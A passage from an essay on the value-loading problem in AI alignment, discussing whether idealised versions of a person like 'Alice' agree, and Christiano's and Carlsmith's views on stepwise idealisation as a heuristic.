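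Agreement of this kind would be enough for an assistant that only has to avoid actions that nearly every version of Alice rejects. It is less reassuring for a system that maximises one version's utility function. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* warns that even if two utility functions are close, the worlds that maximise them may look extremely different. Two versions of Alice could agree about everything she has ever encountered and still disagree about the mirrors and the puppies.

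Another reply is that people already trust some procedures more than others. They trust sleeping on a decision, looking up the facts, or asking what they would think if they weren't angry more than they trust the effects of a blow to the head. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agrees that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but defends it as a useful heuristic, especially for people who are too busy avoiding catastrophe to work out their values. He suggests small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. A slightly better-informed and safer version could choose the next improvement, and would probably choose better than the person can now. Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to defer to such a version.

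Christiano grants that even simple steps involve value judgements, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Suppose Alice's first step is to spend a quiet week in the country before she decides anything. Most people would call that sensible, but she would then choose every later step according to the desires she has when planning lunches at home, and the desires she has at the shop door would have no influence.
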